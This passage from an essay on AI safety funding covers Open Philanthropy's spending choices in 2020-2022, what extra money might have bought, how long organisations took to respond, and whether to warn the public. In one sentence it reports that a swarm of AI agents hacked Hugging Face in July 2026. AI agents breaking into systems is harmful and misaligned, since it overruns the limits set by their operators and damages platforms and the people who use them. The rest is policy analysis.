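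The defence is less convincing for work that did not require strong models. Karnofsky's 2021 essay describes researchers already using human feedback to train models to summarise text, studying how AI systems reach their answers, and trying to stop specially designed pictures from fooling image classifiers. Others worked on theory. OpenAI's instruction tuning, which grew out of the same research on human feedback, had produced clear results with GPT-3 by January 2022.

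Work on information security, such as preventing thieves from copying a trained model, didn't depend on the model's abilities. Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had recognised early that this work was important but had probably been too slow to hire anyone for it. For several years, no one on staff was clearly responsible for it.

Donors also had some influence on how many projects there were. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2024 that the number of catastrophic-risk projects worth funding had been growing by around 50 percent a year, because more people were joining the field. If earlier grants had brought this growth forward by one year, donors in each later year would have had 50 percent more projects to choose from. That assumes money can attract capable people sooner, which is plausible for training programmes but less so for senior researchers.

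FTX's Future Fund accidentally tested whether there was a shortage of projects to fund. It found 76 recipients for its early AI grants within months, so there were projects that existing donors had not funded. The quality of those projects is less certain. Berger later wrote of the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending on catastrophic risks in this period.

When FTX's promises made money seem plentiful, Berger's own foundation helped to buy Wytham Abbey, a large house in Oxford, as a venue for workshops and conferences. After FTX collapsed, the purchase no longer met the foundation's standard, and the foundation asked the owner to sell. Berger still thought that a donor who never made such a grant would be spending too cautiously, but he regretted ignoring how it would look to buy a house that people could mock as an "effective altruist castle". The purchase suggests that money alone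 could have paid for more places for researchers to meet without producing many more researchers.

### What another $30 million could have bought in 2020

The main funders gave about $30 million for AI safety in 2020, with multi-year grants spread over their terms. Doubling that would have added too little to pay for a copy of GPT-3, which Ben Cottier estimated would cost $49 million, and publishing a copy would have helped OpenAI's competitors.

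Salaries were more affordable. FTX later paid some individuals $50,000 for six months of research, and at that rate $10 million would have supported 100 people for a year. But the field had only about 300 technical staff even in 2022, so a hundred newcomers in 2020 would have needed supervision from people who were already busy. Mentorship programmes such as MATS, which was training more than 100 people a year by 2025, deal with this by assigning several newcomers to each experienced researcher. A smaller version in 2020 might have trained a few dozen people, who would have had about two years' experience when ChatGPT appeared.

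Open Philanthropy could also have hired more grantmakers for a small fraction of the $30 million. The critics are most convincing on this point. The foundation needed people to judge proposals even if GPT-3 turned out to be a dead end, so hiring them to prepare for heavy research spending would have been much less risky than the spending itself, which in 2020 was a bet on what larger models would do.

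One of Open Philanthropy's own rules of thumb also implies that it should have spent more in 2020 and less in 2022. When it lacks clear data, the foundation assumes that returns are logarithmic. If a field's total benefit is k × ln(S), where S is the money spent and k reflects the supply of good projects, then one more dollar is worth k/S.

On the same basis, funding in 2022 was $131.9 million, or 4.3 times as much as in 2020. If the supply of projects stayed the same, an extra dollar would have been worth 4.3 times as much in 2020 as in 2022. If the supply grew by 50 percent a year, k was 2.25 times as large by 2022, and an extra dollar would have been worth about 1.9 times as much in 2020 (4.3 ÷ 2.25).

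This calculation is only illustrative, because the growth estimate covers all catastrophic risks and the rule assumes that grantmakers fund the best projects first. In 2020 and 2021 Open Philanthropy had very few people to find those projects. But anyone who accepts the rule should think donors underspent in 2020, even if the amount they could usefully have added was small.

### How long a response takes

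Some of the clearest benefits of early spending came from decisions made before GPT-3. Several researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy helped launch in 2019, supported the American chip export controls of 2022, although an expert at another Open Philanthropy grantee opposed them. Open Philanthropy also says that groups it supported contributed to the British AI safety summit and the American executive order of 2023. Berger thought that without the foundation's work since 2015, fewer experienced people would have been ready to help and policymakers would have acted more slowly. He was assessing his own foundation's record, but the groups he mentions existed before the rush of interest in AI policy.

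Organisations that started after GPT-3 took about as long to have an effect. Redwood Research began in 2021, with Open Philanthropy among its early funders. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Redwood was one of two key organisations that OpenAI called in when a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

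FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, says in *AI in 2025* that it was founded in 2022. It secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is about what the main funders gave the entire field in 2020. Few organisations could have used that much money in their first year, so the same amount offered to FAR.AI in 2022 might have achieved much less.

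These examples support the idea of a delay, but they were chosen in hindsight because they succeeded, and ChatGPT probably helped both organisations grow. There is also little evidence that GPT-3 led people to found them. They do show why one should not judge the response by what it had achieved when ChatGPT came out. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2020 would have finished around 2025, and a research group founded then would have been only two years old at the end of 2022.

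The same delay weakens the case for restraint. It made sense to postpone experiments until there were models worth testing, but not to postpone training the people who would run them. The risk of waiting also depended on how quickly AI improved. If transformative AI had been forty years away, a donor could have waited two years without much harm. GPT-4 arrived less than three years after GPT-3, so much of the preparation had to start before the strongest evidence existed.

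### Whether to warn the public

Many people in AI safety deliberately avoided publicity. Karnofsky's *Cold Takes* gives one reason. It distinguishes "caution", the fear that people will build powerful AI too quickly and carelessly, from "competition", which is concerned mostly with who builds it first. Karnofsky expected most people to prefer competition, because helping the good side win is exciting and often profitable. A government persuaded that AI would transform the world might therefore try to build it faster. Earlier that year, an American commission had recommended much higher spending on AI, largely to stay ahead of China.

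Warnings about AI had already helped create a competitor. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article critical of the movement's narrow base, notes that the writings that frightened people about AI also inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, one contributor offered a second example. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, had heard about AI safety, thought the problem could wait, and started a company to build general AI. Another contributor pointed out that Carmack had become interested when Altman tried to recruit him to OpenAI. The technology apparently attracted him, so his case is weak evidence against warning people.

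The first contributor also worried that publicity would bring grantmakers more applications than they could review well. If 200 people apply for money and 20 have promising projects, a small group of qualified reviewers can probably find most of the promising ones. If publicity brings 2,000 applications, of which 40 are promising, the share of good ones falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the reviewers might find fewer of them. This would have been a problem for Open Philanthropy in 2021, when most of its AI grantmakers had just left.

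Others in the discussion feared that AI safety would become a partisan issue. One claimed that the Obama administration had reduced mercury pollution with little public attention but made little progress on carbon dioxide, which everyone argued about. Someone replied that this confused cause and effect: carbon dioxide became controversial because cutting it would affect so many businesses and people. If AI is similar, silence could only have postponed the controversy until governments proposed rules that cost companies money.

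The essay *Alignment is hard, communicating that is harder*, from September 2022, describes a rough consensus among effective altruists that speaking bluntly about AI risk would cause "social havoc". It also notes that this looked odd, since 80,000 Hours ranked AI safety as the world's most pressing problem but the subject was almost never in the news. Another essay that year, *Cause exploration prizes: expanding communication about AGI*, argued that the lack of public awareness would obstruct policy, because voters who had never heard of the danger would not support laws against it.

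The Existential Risk Observatory, a small Amsterdam organisation founded in May 2021, tried to tell the public about threats to humanity's survival. Its founders looked at social media responses to earlier articles on the subject and found little sign of panic or political division. They expected wider awareness to bring more researchers, money and government attention.

In January 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory reported its first results. Dutch national newspapers had published seven articles about AI and existential risk in 2021 without its help, and it had added two opinion articles. The two newspapers that ran them claimed about 1.2 million readers. The organisation cited research in which 15 to 20 percent of people who read an opinion article changed their minds, about half of them lastingly. At that rate, 90,000 to 120,000 people would have lastingly changed their minds if every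 reader of the newspapers had read the articles, so the true number must have been much smaller. Later in 2022 a leading columnist took up the subject, and the coverage was mostly constructive. The two Dutch articles show that sober coverage was possible before ChatGPT, but they are too little evidence to rule out a backlash against a large campaign in Washington.

The backlash came after the warnings of 2023. Berger wrote that an organised lobby against AI safety rules emerged in 2024 on a scale he had not predicted, and wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped. That year California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to assess risks before releasing their models. Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, blamed such failures largely on ignorance, since by its measurements only about 15 percent of Americans were aware that AI might threaten humanity's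 existence. Berger noted that the bill's original version mobilised some influential opponents. His explanation fits this case better, because the legislature passed the bill despite the low awareness.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, thought publicity had received too much credit for what had gone well. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he attributed most concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked behind the scenes for years. His examples included the chip controls, government AI safety institutes and companies' safety policies. He accepted that public argument might be necessary, but thought it was only a small part of the work.

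The risk that a public warning would help competitors was greatest in 2020, before Google had seen how useful a larger model would be. Campaigners could not have explained why larger versions of GPT-3 might be dangerous without advertising how powerful they could become. By autumn 2022 the big companies had built such models themselves and would have learned little from a warning. The release of ChatGPT started the investment rush that followed.

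Advocates could also brief officials without a public campaign. Some had been doing this in Britain, though it had little effect on policy before 2023.
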